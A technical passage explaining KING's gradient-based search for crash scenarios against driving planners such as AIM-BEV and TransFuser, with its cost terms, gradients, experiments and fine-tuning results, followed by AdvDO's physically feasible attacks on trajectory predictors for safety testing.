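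An average over time can give a steady follower a better score than a crash, as in the five-step example in the previous section. The stopping rule reduces this problem because the search ends at the first valid crash. A crash doesn't have to score better than a near miss, as long as the optimizer reaches one while reducing the average. Yin and colleagues still found that both the average and the minimum can mislead the search on recorded traffic.

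The repulsion term applies only to the closest pair of adversaries, at the moment when they are closest. If the gap between them is under 1.25 m, widening it lowers the cost. Beyond 1.25 m the term is constant, so its gradient is zero and it doesn't push the vehicles further apart. Hanselmann and colleagues report only that this threshold worked well in practice. It is small enough not to affect normal traffic, because two 2 m wide cars centred in adjacent 3.5 m lanes are 1.5 m apart.

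The off-road term starts from a map that is 1 where cars may not drive and 0 where they may. This map has no useful gradient, so KING blurs it with a Gaussian of variance 1 m² and takes the blurred value at all four corners of each adversary's box. Checking the corners detects a car whose centre is on the road but whose front wheel is on the pavement. If the Gaussian has a total weight of 1 and the road edge is straight, the blurred value is 0.5 at the edge, 0.31 half a metre inside it, 0.16 at one metre and 0.02 at two metres, so the term has little effect on a car in the middle of a wide road.

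The number of adversaries is known before the search starts, so Hanselmann and colleagues set the weights separately for each:

| Adversaries | Numbers to optimize | Repulsion weight λ | Off-road weight γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 160 | 0 | 20 |
| 2 | 320 | 5 | 23 |
| 4 | 640 | 3 | 20 |

With a single adversary, the weighted repulsion is zero because there is no other adversary to avoid. With two, shifting the attacking adversary's whole path 10 cm towards the ego vehicle lowers the attraction term by at most 0.1. If the two adversaries are less than 1.25 m apart and the shift also brings them 10 cm closer together, the weighted repulsion rises by 0.5, so the optimizer does not move the path closer to the ego vehicle.

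The off-road weight is similarly strict. When a corner of the adversary's vehicle is on a straight road edge, the blurred map has a slope of 0.4 per metre, or 8 after weighting. The slope of the attraction term at the same time step is at most 1. The two balance when the corner is about 2 m inside the edge, so the attraction term will seldom pull an adversary across a traffic island towards the ego vehicle.

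The cost contains no term for lanes, traffic rules or comfort, so an adversary can drive into the opposing lane without penalty as long as it stays on the road surface. The cost also does not account for whether the ego vehicle could have avoided the crash. Hanselmann and colleagues check this after the search by letting the rule-based expert drive the ego vehicle through the finished scene.

### The direct and indirect paths

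The adversary's controls affect the cost in two ways. They move the adversary, and they change what the planner observes, which may move the ego vehicle. Write s(t) for the adversary's state, u(t) for its controls and e(t) for the state of the ego vehicle. If f is the vehicle model, R the renderer and π the planner together with its controllers, then

```
s(t+1) = f( s(t), u(t) )
e(t+1) = f( e(t), π( R(s(t), e(t)) ) )
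```

The cost depends on both sequences of states, so the chain rule gives two sums for the control at step k:

```
dC/du(k) = Σₜ ∂C/∂s(t) · ds(t)/du(k)      (direct path)
         + Σₜ ∂C/∂e(t) · de(t)/du(k)      (indirect path)
```

The factor ds(t)/du(k) is the product of the vehicle model's Jacobians from the first section. The corresponding factor for the ego vehicle has to be built up step by step:

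```
de(t+1)/du(k) = E(t) · de(t)/du(k) + G(t) · ds(t)/du(k)
```

E(t) describes how a change in the ego vehicle's state affects its state at the next step. G(t) describes how a change in the adversary's current state affects the ego vehicle's next state. It is the product of three derivatives: the renderer's with respect to the adversary's state, the planner's with respect to its observation, and the vehicle model's with respect to the ego vehicle's commands.

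The sequence starts from zero because the planner cannot react to a control before its effects become visible. Under the update equations given earlier, steering at step k rotates the adversary's box at step k+1. The planner can then issue different commands, which change the ego vehicle's speed and heading at k+2 and its position at k+3. The heading change turns the ego vehicle's box, so the indirect path can start to affect distances half a second after the steering command.

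KING sets G(t) to zero. Since de(t)/du(k) starts at zero and nothing is added to it, it stays zero for the whole run, and only the direct path remains. This does not change the gradients of the two penalty terms, because they depend only on the adversaries. The gradient of the attraction term leaves out the planner's response, so it is correct for an ego vehicle that would repeat its last path exactly, however the adversary moved.

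This approximation is sometimes exact. AIM-BEV's grid does not cover the area behind the ego vehicle, so while an adversary stays there, small changes to its path cannot affect the planner's output.

### Updating the controls

Adam, an optimizer that is standard for training neural networks, keeps a running average of each control's gradient and another of the gradient's square. It then changes the control by

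```
−0.005 × (average gradient) / √(average squared gradient)
```

If a control's gradient stays roughly constant, the ratio is close to 1 or −1, and the control moves by about 0.005 per iteration whatever the gradient's size. This removes the imbalance between steering and acceleration in the worked example. It also largely cancels the tendency of a plain gradient step to change early controls more than late ones, although an early change still affects the path more.

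KING's running average gives each new gradient a weight of 0.2, so the update direction depends mostly on the last few iterations. In the running average of squared gradients, each new value has a weight of 0.001 with one adversary and 0.01 with two or four. The larger weight makes this average adapt faster, which may help when the minimum in the attraction term switches from one adversary to another and their gradients change abruptly.

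Each search has 180 seconds on a single GPU, and one iteration takes about two seconds, so KING has roughly 90 to 100 iterations. A control that moved in the same direction at every iteration would change by about 0.5 in total, a quarter of its range. The search therefore stays fairly close to the traffic it started from, even though no term in the objective requires it.

An adversary far from the ego vehicle may receive only a tiny gradient from the off-road term, but because Adam rescales gradients, it still changes the adversary's controls at nearly the full rate. This may contribute to a fault that Hanselmann and colleagues describe, in which vehicles not involved in the crash change lanes for no reason or drift into oncoming lanes. They suggest penalizing distance from the lane centre, but expect this to produce fewer crashes and exclude some unusual situations worth testing.

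### How the planner's reaction re-enters

After each update, KING reruns the scene from the beginning with the planner in control. If the planner now brakes earlier, the next gradient uses the distances to the ego vehicle's new path. The search is still closed-loop, even though the gradient leaves out the planner's reaction, because each iteration's new run includes it.

An invented one-dimensional example shows when the direct gradient is good enough. Suppose the ego vehicle retreats by r metres for every metre the adversary advances. The true change in the gap is −(1 − r) metres per metre of advance, while the direct path alone gives −1. If r is 0.3 and the adversary advances one metre per iteration, a gap of 10 m shrinks by 0.7 m each time and closes at the fifteenth iteration. The direct gradient exaggerates the progress but has the right sign as long as r is below 1, and the exaggeration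 has little effect on Adam's step size because Adam normalises the gradient's scale.

If r is 1.2, the ego vehicle retreats faster than the adversary advances. Each iteration widens the gap by 0.2 m, and KING moves the adversary forward again. The full gradient would have the opposite sign. Hanselmann and colleagues expect the indirect path to matter more as planners become robust to attacks. This example gives one reason, which is that the direct path works well against a planner that hardly reacts to danger but can give a gradient with the wrong sign when the planner evades well.

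In real traffic, with many controls, the loss is usually less severe. The direct path gives no gradient towards crashes that depend on provoking a reaction, such as when a vehicle edges towards the ego vehicle's lane and makes the ego vehicle swerve into a second car. KING may still find such a crash by chance, because every rollout simulates the ego vehicle's reactions.

### What access each version needs

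To compute the direct path, the tester needs the ego vehicle's trajectory from each run, a map of the drivable area and the adversaries' vehicle model. The planner can be a compiled program, as long as the tester can run it repeatedly from the same starting scene. A black-box search requires much the same access.

For this reason KING also works on TransFuser, a driving agent that uses a front camera and lidar. CARLA's graphics engine produces the images and laser scans for the positions that the bicycle model computes, and TransFuser outputs waypoints. TransFuser is a neural network with public weights, so a tester could differentiate it. But the graphics engine provides no derivative of the pixels with respect to the cars' positions, so the indirect path needs more than white-box access to the planner.

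Leaving out the indirect path removes the need to differentiate the renderer, but the renderer still has to run at every step. This is practical with CARLA's engine but would not be with a video-generation model. In *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*, Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues (2026) estimate that such a model takes about 1.4 GPU-hours per scene and that an attack needs about sixty renders. Yin and colleagues object to pairing two simulators because passing scenes between the bicycle model and CARLA is cumbersome and the two may simulate a car's motion differently.

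AIM-BEV is the planner for which Hanselmann and colleagues could compute both paths. They draw its input grid with a differentiable rasterizer. An ordinary rasterizer marks each 20 cm cell as occupied or free, so moving a car by 5 cm may not change any cell. A differentiable one lets cell values vary gradually with the car's position, so even a small movement affects the planner's input. In their experiments, they found slightly fewer crashes with the full gradient than with the direct path in the same computing time, mainly because each iteration took longer.

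### Making the full gradient usable

A differentiable renderer and planner were not enough, because other parts of the simulation had flat regions. The vehicle model from Chen and colleagues resets negative speeds to zero, to stop a braking car from rolling backwards. Whenever this reset applies, a small change in throttle has no effect and the gradient is zero. For the indirect path the timing is unfortunate, since an ego vehicle that brakes to a halt is often reacting to the adversary. Hanselmann and colleagues replaced the reset with a softplus function:

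```
speed = (1/7) log( 1 + exp(7v) )
```

Here v is the speed before correction, in metres per second. At 1 m/s the function changes almost nothing. At zero its slope is 0.5 and it adds 0.1 m/s, the largest error it can make in a single step. At −0.5 m/s the slope is only about 0.03, but this still lets some gradient through. The shape parameter of 7 is a compromise, because a larger value would reduce the error but also flatten the slope below zero. Since the same model moves the adversaries, a stopped adversary also keeps a gradient on its throttle.

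The controllers that turn waypoints into commands also had hard limits. Throttle, for example, is capped at 0.75, so the controller's output has zero slope for any request above that. KING replaces the cap with a soft limit, 0.75 tanh(x) for a requested throttle x, which approaches 0.75 without reaching it. A tanh function also keeps the steering command between −1 and 1. Hanselmann and colleagues tuned these functions to stay close to the original controllers, so that the attack would still apply to essentially the same driving agent.

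Braking required more care, because the original controller either brakes or doesn't. The soft version blends acceleration with full braking, using a weight α between 0 and 1 that depends on the desired speed, which the controller derives from the spacing of the first two waypoints. Below 0.6 m/s the controller treats the desired speed as a request for an emergency stop:

```
desired speed below 0.6 m/s:   α = sigmoid( −10 (desired speed − 0.6) )
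otherwise:                     α = tanh( max(0, current speed − desired speed) )
```

The two formulas give different values at the threshold. For a car travelling at 4 m/s, α is almost 1 if the desired speed is just above 0.6 m/s and 0.5 if it is just below. The published algorithm therefore still contains a jump, which backpropagation does not capture, for the reason Suh and colleagues' step function illustrates. The range of desired speeds is narrow, so the practical effect is probably small.

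Even with these changes, the gradients exploded when Hanselmann and colleagues used both paths. The bicycle model alone cannot cause this. The indirect path adds the derivatives of the planner and the rasterizer at every step, and a change in the ego vehicle's position also shifts the next grid, which the planner then takes as input.

Their remedy was to limit the norm, or overall size, of the gradient g that passes through the grid:

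```
g ← g · min( 1, 0.05 / ‖g‖ )
```

Gradients with a norm below 0.05 pass unchanged, and larger ones are scaled down to a norm of 0.05 without changing direction. The limit applies at the grid, so it does not affect the direct path. When it takes effect, it changes the balance between the two paths, and their sum is no longer the exact derivative of the cost.

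## KING: what the experiments found

Hanselmann and colleagues (2022) compared KING's direct gradient with the clipped full gradient and five black-box searches, all attacking AIM-BEV. They used 80 ego routes through junctions, 20 from each of four CARLA towns. Each route was run with one, two and four adversaries, making 240 starting scenes. Every method had 180 seconds per scene, and the same test determined whether a crash was valid.

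AIM-BEV drove reasonably well when it was not under attack. It crashed on 2.4% of the routes in a set with mostly sparse traffic. On 82 short routes through crowded intersections in Town10, a town the search did not use, it crashed on 17.5%, compared with 3.7% for the rule-based expert. Both sets of routes included hazards that CARLA's developers had designed by hand.

### Crash rates

Random search, the simplest of the five black-box methods, randomly perturbs the starting controls. SimBA is a greedy version that keeps a random change only if it improves the score. CMA-ES, an evolutionary algorithm, samples a group of candidates and shifts its sampling towards the better ones. Bandit-TD estimates a gradient from differences between scores. Bayesian optimization works as in AdvSim. The table gives the percentage of scenes in which each method succeeded.

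| Method | 1 adversary | 2 adversaries | 4 adversaries | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KING, direct path | 86.3 | 82.5 | 78.8 | 82.5 |
| KING, both paths | 81.3 | 76.3 | 80.0 | 79.2 |
| CMA-ES | 67.5 | 75.0 | 62.5 | 68.3 |
| Random search | 62.5 | 68.8 | 68.8 | 66.7 |
| Bayesian optimization | 63.8 | 68.8 | 63.8 | 65.0 |
| SimBA | 60.0 | 71.3 | 61.3 | 64.2 |
| Bandit-TD | 37.5 | 30.0 | 21.3 | 29.6 |

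KING succeeded in 198 of the 240 scenes (82.5%), and CMA-ES, the best black-box method overall, succeeded in 164 (68.3%). Hanselmann and colleagues claim a success rate 20% higher than that of black-box optimization. This is a relative figure, and the absolute difference is about 14 percentage points. Random perturbations were enough for success in two thirds of the scenes.

KING led the best black-box method by 15 routes out of 80 with one adversary, 6 with two and 8 with four. If the routes were independent samples, two equally good methods would often differ by about five routes, so the two-adversary result is weak evidence by itself. The overall lead is more than three times its standard error. This slightly overstates the strength of the evidence because the same 80 ego routes appear at all three traffic densities, but chance is still an unlikely explanation.

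Bandit-TD did badly even though it also follows a gradient. An iteration took 4.4 seconds, so it had time for only about 40, and each had to estimate between 160 and 640 derivatives from a few scores. Hanselmann and colleagues found that it closed part of the gap to the other black-box methods when given a larger time budget.

### Speed and the number of controls

The second measure is the GPU time a method needed to cause a crash in half of the scenes. The number in brackets is the approximate number of iterations, calculated by dividing this time by the time per iteration.

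| Method | 1 adversary | 2 adversaries | 4 adversaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| KING, direct path | 10.0 s (6) | 7.0 s (4) | 6.4 s (3) |
| KING, both paths | 17.6 s (6) | 11.6 s (4) | 13.1 s (4) |
| CMA-ES | 9.3 s (7) | 6.7 s (5) | 9.4 s (6) |
| Random search | 9.3 s (7) | 7.4 s (5) | 15.2 s (10) |

KING was no faster than random search or CMA-ES with one adversary, but with four it took about two thirds as long as CMA-ES and less than half as long as random search. The backward pass makes each KING iteration slower. With one adversary, an iteration took 1.78 seconds, compared with 1.30 for random search. KING needed slightly fewer iterations at every traffic density, which would matter more with a planner or simulator that needs more compute.

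Half of the scenes needed very few iterations. In six iterations, KING can change each command by only about 0.03 on a scale from −1 to 1. Small changes are often enough because they accumulate. In the bicycle model, a car at 4 m/s that holds one extra degree of steering is almost 5 m off its line after 10 seconds and about 19 m after 20. The adversaries also start on routes near the ego vehicle's. The choice of starting scenes can account for most of the crashes. In a later comparison in *OnCue* (2026), 76.3% of KING's collisions came from the starting conditions. Hanselmann and colleagues suggest that starting from recorded traffic may be better in practice, and Yin and colleagues later tried this.

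The time to 50% therefore measures how quickly a method finds crashes in the easier half of the scenes. With one adversary, random search found these crashes as quickly as KING, but by the 180-second limit it had succeeded in only 62.5% of scenes, compared with 86.3% for KING. At this traffic density, the gradient helped mainly in the harder scenes, where random perturbations rarely make the cars collide.

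Black-box search slows down with four adversaries partly because it has 640 controls to adjust and each run gives it one score instead of 640 derivatives. In *Near-Optimal Lower Bounds for Randomized Algorithms in Exact Value Zeroth-Order Convex Optimization*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove that for convex functions with bounded slope and d variables, any method that uses only function values needs, in the worst case, about d times as many evaluations as a gradient method, up to logarithmic factors. Intuitively, a random direction typically has a component along the gradient of about 1/√160, or 8%, with one adversary's 160 controls, but only 4% with 640. A random step of fixed length therefore makes half as much progress with four adversaries as with one.

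The worst case is too pessimistic here because a crash cost function is not convex and the search can stop long before it reaches a minimum. In *Gradientless Descent*, Golovin, Karro and colleagues (2019) show that for well-behaved functions that depend mainly on k combinations of n variables, the number of evaluations their random search method needs grows with k log n instead of n. If k stayed the same, going from 160 to 640 variables would then take about 27% more evaluations, whereas growth proportional to n would take four times as many. This may be why random search performs about as well as KING for a single adversary. Whether that car hits the ego vehicle depends mostly on its position at one moment, and a few broad changes, such as driving a little faster or drifting to the left, largely determine that position.

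With four adversaries, the search fails if any of them leaves the road or hits another adversary. If, for illustration, each car independently had an 80% chance of staying within these rules after a random perturbation, all four would do so only 41% of the time. Hanselmann and colleagues say most black-box methods did worse with four adversaries than with two because every adversary had to remain plausible. AdvSim's crash rate also fell when the number of adversaries rose from two to five.

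KING's lead in crash rate was largest with one adversary, where the search space is smallest, so the number of controls does not fully explain the results. A second car gives a black-box search another chance of finding one that is already close to the ego vehicle's path, which partly makes up for the extra controls. Hanselmann and colleagues use this to explain why the black-box methods improved from one adversary to two.

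### What the planner's gradient added

Also backpropagating through AIM-BEV and the rasterizer raised the time per iteration from 1.90 to 3.26 seconds. The full gradient therefore had about 55 iterations per scene, compared with 95 for the direct path, and it succeeded in 190 scenes instead of 198. With four adversaries, it succeeded on one more route than the direct path. In an earlier version of the paper, released in April 2022, Hanselmann and colleagues reported an overall crash rate of 75.8% for the full gradient. The published figure is 79.2%, a change as large as the remaining gap between the full gradient and the direct path.

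The two gradients performed almost identically per iteration. Both needed about six iterations to succeed in half of the scenes with one adversary, and about four in half of those with two. Hanselmann and colleagues also found similar crash rates at equal iteration counts in a separate run of up to 250 iterations. That run used a preliminary version of the full gradient, which performed slightly worse than the published one.

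The experiment gives testers good reason to leave out the planner's gradient when attacking AIM-BEV on a limited budget, but it is weaker evidence about planners in general. Clipping the gradient through the grid may have removed some of the information that Hanselmann and colleagues wanted to test. The direct path also left only 42 of the 240 scenes without a crash, and some of those may not allow a valid crash, so even a much better gradient could not have raised the total by much.

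AIM-BEV is also an easy case for the direct path. It plans from a single frame, with no memory of how other cars have been moving, and it often fails to yield or brake when they behave unusually. Because it reacts so little, the direct gradient is nearly correct, as in the earlier one-dimensional example. Hanselmann and colleagues conjectured that the full gradient matters more against robust planners. They could have tested this on the fine-tuned AIM-BEV described below, but they report no new search against it with either gradient. Seyam and colleagues later built a method whose gradients do pass through a stand-in for the planner.

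### Other optimizers and simpler costs

A search over a few hundred controls is small by the standards of neural networks, which makes second-order methods look attractive. These methods use the curvature of the cost as well as its slope, and so usually need fewer steps. Newton's method requires the Hessian, the matrix of all second derivatives, which has 640 × 640 entries for four adversaries. Hanselmann and colleagues measured the time per iteration:

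| Method | 1 adversary | 2 adversaries | 4 adversaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order (Adam) | 1.8 s | 1.9 s | 2.0 s |
| Newton's method | 81 s | 157 s | 317 s |

Newton's method takes about half a second per control at every density, as one would expect if each row of the Hessian needs its own backward pass. The 180-second budget is enough for two Newton steps with one adversary but less than one with four.

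L-BFGS avoids computing the Hessian by estimating curvature from successive gradients. In the four-adversary scenes it reached a crash rate of 65.0%, compared with 78.8% for Adam, and took 16.8 seconds instead of 6.4 to cause crashes in half of them. Hanselmann and colleagues give two reasons. L-BFGS may evaluate the cost function several times per iteration, up to five in their best setting, and each evaluation requires a full simulation. It also tends to get stuck in local minima, where every small change to the controls raises the cost even though very different controls would cause a crash. Random search did slightly better than L-BFGS on the same scenes, at 68.8%, so exact gradients do not guarantee an advantage.

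The cost function matters as much as the optimizer. In the four-adversary scenes, Hanselmann and colleagues removed the two penalty terms separately and together:

| Terms in the cost | Crash rate | Time per iteration |
|---|---|---|
| Attraction only | 60.0% | 1.59 s |
| Attraction and repulsion | 66.3% | 1.59 s |
| Attraction and off-road | 57.5% | 2.03 s |
| All three | 78.8% | 2.03 s |

KING did worse than random search when it used only the attraction term. The gradient moves an adversary towards the ego vehicle, but without the penalties the adversary may cut across a pavement or hit another adversary on the way, and then the crash does not count. Adding only the off-road penalty lowered the crash rate slightly. Hanselmann and colleagues attribute this to the extra computing time, although the difference is only two routes. Adding both penalties gained 15 routes. The penalties probably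 work better together because a search has to satisfy both rules at once, and an adversary that stays on the road has less space to avoid the others.

### The crashes and whether the ego vehicle could avoid them

Hanselmann and colleagues also used KING to attack TransFuser in scenes with four adversaries. It caused crashes in about 80% of them, roughly the same rate as for AIM-BEV. On the Town10 routes, each agent had crashed 17.5% of the time. The comparison shows how much a targeted search can expose, but it gives little evidence about the benefit of using gradients, because Hanselmann and colleagues ran no black-box search on TransFuser.

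KING sorted the avoidable crashes into six groups with k-means, a clustering algorithm. The groups include cut-ins, rear-end and head-on collisions, failed merges, side collisions with oncoming traffic, and right-angle collisions in intersections. Cut-ins, rear-end and head-on collisions were the most frequent, but no group dominated. Many of the situations look easy to handle. AIM-BEV failed to brake for a car stopped between two lanes, and it hit another that was slightly off its lane centre. TransFuser did not slow down for a car standing in the middle of an intersection. In a roundabout, AIM-BEV's restricted view made merging dangerous, a weakness that CARLA's normal traffic seldom exposes.

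The two agents have different sensors but share many of these failures, so Hanselmann and colleagues attribute them to the training data. Both agents learned from ordinary CARLA traffic, in which cars stay close to their lane centres and stop where they should.

When the rule-based expert drove the ego vehicle through the finished scenes, it avoided 76% (about 48 of 63) of the crashes that KING had caused for AIM-BEV with four adversaries.

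The KING paper compares its method with a cruder way of producing critical scenes. The cruder method takes the adversary that comes closest to the ego vehicle, shifts and turns it at random one or two seconds before the closest approach, and lets the scene continue. Its most productive setting, with shifts of up to 2 m, caused crashes in 61% of scenes, but the expert could avoid only 53% of those crashes. That left 26 usable scenes from 80 routes, about half as many as KING produced.

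The expert is an imperfect test of whether a scenario is solvable. It avoids collisions by braking alone, so a crash that only a swerve could prevent counts as unsolvable. It can also succeed without ever being in danger, because it drives from the first step at its own speed and may reach the meeting point several seconds before or after AIM-BEV did. Its success shows that a safe trajectory existed at the start of the 20 seconds, but AIM-BEV may still have had no way to avoid the crash by the time the adversary's behaviour became visibly dangerous.

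The crash rates also include scenes in which uninvolved cars make the needless lane changes described earlier. Hanselmann and colleagues show examples of such scenes but do not count them, and they argue that the scenes are still useful for training.

### Fine-tuning on the generated scenes

For the training experiment, the researchers ran KING with four adversaries on a much larger set of routes and kept the roughly 300 scenes with crashes that the expert could avoid. They held out 20% for testing, with no ego starting position shared between the two parts. The expert's driving in the generated scenes provided about 8,000 training samples, compared with 91,000 (12.6 hours of driving) in AIM-BEV's original data. They then fine-tuned the trained AIM-BEV on the original data, on the KING data, or on a mixture with 40% KING data in every batch.

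| Further training | Crashes, held-out KING scenes | Crashes, Town10 | Driving score, Town10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 17.5% | 86.7 |
| Original data | 57.1% | 19.5% | 86.9 |
| KING data | 28.6% | 6.1% | 88.4 |
| Mixture | 28.6% | 8.1% | 90.2 |

The driving score, out of 100, combines the share of the route that the planner completes with penalties for collisions and traffic violations.

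The drop in crash rate from 100% to 28.6% exaggerates the benefit of the KING data. The starting crash rate is 100% because the test set contains only scenes in which the original AIM-BEV crashed. The adversaries in these scenes follow fixed paths, so a planner that drives a little faster or slower may miss them. More training on the original data alone reduced the crash rate to 57.1%, although it did not make the planner any safer in Town10. Only the remaining 28.6 points, 40% of the total drop, are attributable to the KING data.

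The test set was 20% of around 300 scenes, or about 60. The reported crash rates of 57.14% and 28.57% are four sevenths and two sevenths, so the number of scenes must be divisible by seven and was probably 56 or 63. With 56 scenes, the planner crashed in 32 after training on the original data and in 16 after training on the mixture. Sampling error alone gives the 28.57% rate a margin of about 12 points in either direction, but the difference between 32 and 16 crashes is still too large to attribute to chance in the choice of scenes. Hanselmann and colleagues report a spread of zero for these figures, but they calculated it from three evaluations of the same trained network, so it does not measure how much the result would change if they trained the network again.

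Town10 is a more convincing test in one respect, since KING did not generate its traffic and neither the original data nor the KING data came from that town. With the mixture, the average number of crashes on the 82 routes fell from about 14 to 7. The benefit carried over to hazards that people had designed, whereas the planner P3, after retraining on AdvSim's scenes, had improved mainly against other generated scenes. But the numbers are small, and if the two sets of results came from independent samples of 82 routes, the improvement would be about 1.8 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Training on the KING data alone led to even fewer crashes, but AIM-BEV then completed slightly less of its routes, 91.9% compared with 94.4% for the mixture.

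On Longest6, a benchmark of long urban, rural and highway routes in dense traffic, Hanselmann and colleagues measured a driving score of 35.4 before fine-tuning on the mixture and 38.8 after it. The standard deviations were 1.6 and 3.0, so the gain is hard to distinguish from variation between runs. Longest6 also tests skills that KING's scenes do not target, such as changing lanes safely and keeping to a lane over long distances.

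## AdvDO: misleading a planner through its trajectory predictor

AIM-BEV and TransFuser, the agents that KING attacked, produce waypoints directly from a view of the scene. Many other driving systems first use a trajectory predictor, usually a neural network, which takes the recent positions of nearby road users and estimates where each will be over the next few seconds. The planner then chooses a path that avoids the predicted positions. An adversary can therefore disrupt the ego vehicle's driving without heading for it. It can drive a slightly altered path that leads to a wrong prediction, and the planner then responds to a manoeuvre that never happens.

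*On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a car drives straight in the lane next to the ego vehicle. Zhang and colleagues shifted the car's observed positions by at most half a metre over three seconds. The predicted path then lay on average 1.27 m to the left of the true one, compared with 0.18 m before, and crossed the ego vehicle's path as if the car were changing lanes. Under the planning rules of Apollo, Baidu's driving software, the ego vehicle would brake at 12 m/s² to let the car in, hard enough for a vehicle behind to run into it. They also reproduced the attack on Apollo itself in a simulator.

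Their attack moves the observed positions directly. In AdvDO, Cao and colleagues kept the same target but optimized the adversary's acceleration and curvature, so a kinematic bicycle model generates every altered path.

### A gradient that has to pass through the predictor

KING can ignore the planner's derivatives because the adversary's own position appears in its cost. In AdvDO, the adversary's path affects the main term of the cost only through the predictor. If E is the prediction error, Ŷ the predicted positions and s(t) the adversary's state at an observed step, the derivative with respect to the control at step k is

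```
dE/du(k) = Σₜ  ∂E/∂Ŷ · ∂Ŷ/∂s(t) · ds(t)/du(k)
```

The last factor is the product of vehicle-model Jacobians. The middle factor is the predictor's derivative, and without it the sum is zero, so AdvDO needs white-box access to the predictor. It doesn't need access to the planner because the search never runs it. The search maximizes prediction error, and any crash is a side effect.

Cao and colleagues also give the attacker the past and future trajectories of every road user. They cite Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even if an opponent knows how it works. Knowing the future trajectories is a stronger assumption than knowing the network, since an attacker on a real road could only estimate them. Zhang and colleagues, whose attack also requires future trajectories, found that estimates are good enough because the effect depends mostly on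 the adversary's own path.

### Recovering controls from two positions per second

Cao and colleagues used nuScenes, an urban driving dataset that provides two positions per second. The predictor receives four past positions and predicts the next twelve, which cover six seconds. Unlike in KING, the starting controls are unknown, and they are hard to estimate accurately from positions half a second apart.

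For example, suppose a car travels at a steady 10 m/s, so that its positions, given every half second, are 5 m apart, and the next gap is 5.5 m. Dividing distance by time gives a speed of 11 m/s over that gap, and therefore an acceleration of 2 m/s², just within AdvSim's limit. But a car that enters the gap at 10 m/s and accelerates steadily needs 4 m/s² to cover 5.5 m in half a second. It could also accelerate at 8 m/s² for a quarter of a second and then brake equally hard, so the positions alone do not determine whether the car stays within the limit.

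AdvDO therefore reconstructs a denser path before attacking. It joins the recorded positions with straight lines and places extra points along them. It then runs the bicycle model in reverse, computing speed from the spacing of the points, heading from the direction between them, and acceleration and curvature from the changes in speed and heading. These first estimates are rough, because a path made of straight lines turns abruptly at every recorded position. AdvDO improves them with five steps of Adam on

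```
mean squared distance from the recorded positions + penalty on extreme dynamics
```

The optimizer changes the controls, not the points, so the reconstructed path always obeys the vehicle model. It outputs these controls and the path they produce, which passes close to the recorded positions.

### The attack objective

The attack starts from the recovered controls and minimizes

```
−E + α · closeness + β · deviation + γ · dynamics

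E         = average distance between predicted and true future positions
closeness = average over other vehicles of  1 / (distance in metres + 1)
deviation = h( distance from the original path / 1 m )
dynamics  = Σ h( (x − lower limit) / (upper limit − lower limit) )
h(z)      = z − sigmoid(z) + 0.5
```

The dynamics sum runs over heading, speed, acceleration and curvature. Cao and colleagues set α to 0.3 and β to 0.1. They print a plus sign before E, but the attack has to increase the prediction error while reducing the penalties.

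The closeness term is 1 at zero distance, 0.5 at one metre and 0.1 at nine metres. It pushes the adversary away from other vehicles, the opposite of KING's attraction term. The deviation term keeps the altered path near the original, because a large change to the observed path might mean that the car really is doing something else. Cao and colleagues call h a soft clipping function and describe 1 m, about half the spare width of a lane, as the tolerance. As published, h is almost a straight line, with values of 0.77 at 1 m and 1.62 at 2 m, so its slope barely changes at the tolerance. After weighting, moving one metre off the original path adds a penalty of about 0.08, while each extra metre of prediction error gains 1.

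The published dynamics term is similarly odd. Because h keeps falling below zero, the formula rewards values under the lower limit, such as braking harder than the car can. The code may differ from the formula, and AdvDO does not rely on this term alone. It also uses projected gradient descent, which moves any out-of-range control back to the nearest limit after each gradient step. After 30 steps, every acceleration and curvature is within the limits taken from AdvSim.

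A planner receives a new prediction every half-second, so misleading it once may achieve little. To attack several predictions in a row, AdvDO sums the objective over them and optimizes one longer path. Each position on that path is an input to up to four successive predictions, first as the newest observation and later as an older one, and has to be harmful each time.

### Results on nuScenes

In 2022, Cao and colleagues tested AdvDO in 150 scenes on AgentFormer and Trajectron++, two leading predictors of the time. One version of AdvDO holds the adversary's state fixed at the start of the observed path, and the other holds it fixed at the moment of prediction. The table gives the results for AgentFormer with a map as an additional input.

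| Attack | Average error | Error after 6 s | Off-road predictions | Paths violating the curvature limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.83 m | 3.81 m | 4.7% | 0% |
| Search attack (Zhang and colleagues) | 2.34 m | 4.78 m | 6.6% | 10% |
| Search attack, corrected limits | 1.88 m | 3.89 m | 4.8% | 0% |
| AdvDO, state fixed at prediction | 2.23 m | 4.54 m | 6.3% | 0% |
| AdvDO, state fixed at the start | 3.39 m | 5.75 m | 10.4% | 0% |

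The search attack allows speeds, accelerations and changes in acceleration within three standard deviations of the dataset's mean. Cao and colleagues object that the recorded data contain accelerations above 20 m/s², while even a top sports car reaches only about 10 m/s². The search attack also limits how fast the heading changes instead of limiting curvature, which corresponds more directly to the steering angle. Across both predictors, each with and without a map, the original attack raised the average error by 0.46 to 0.66 m. After Cao and colleagues corrected both faults, it raised the error by at most 0.07 m, while AdvDO raised it by 1.3 to 1.6 m.

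This does not show that feasible attacks on positions must be weak. When a path violates a limit, the search attack shrinks the entire change until the path complies, and at two positions per second the limits are easy to violate. Moving a single position by d metres changes the acceleration at that point by 2d/0.5², or 8d, so a limit of 2 m/s² allows a shift of only 25 cm if the neighbouring positions stay fixed. But an adversary that accelerates by an extra 1 m/s² throughout the observed 1.5 seconds ends up 1.1 m further along. Such coordinated shifts are easier to find by searching over controls than by adjusting each position separately.

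Both attacks in this comparison follow gradients through the predictor for 30 steps, so AdvDO's advantage comes from the vehicle model. Zhang and colleagues tested how much the gradient itself helps by comparing projected gradient descent with particle swarm optimization, a black-box search, on another dataset. The two methods increased the prediction error by similar amounts, but projected gradient descent needed smaller shifts. An observed path of six positions has only 12 coordinates, far fewer than KING's 160 to 640 controls, so the search benefits less from a gradient.

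### Feasible paths and plausible driving

The limits on acceleration and curvature ensure that a car could have driven the path, so nobody can dismiss a wrong prediction by calling the path impossible. But projection onto these limits guarantees the violation rate of zero, so that rate is not evidence of realistic driving.

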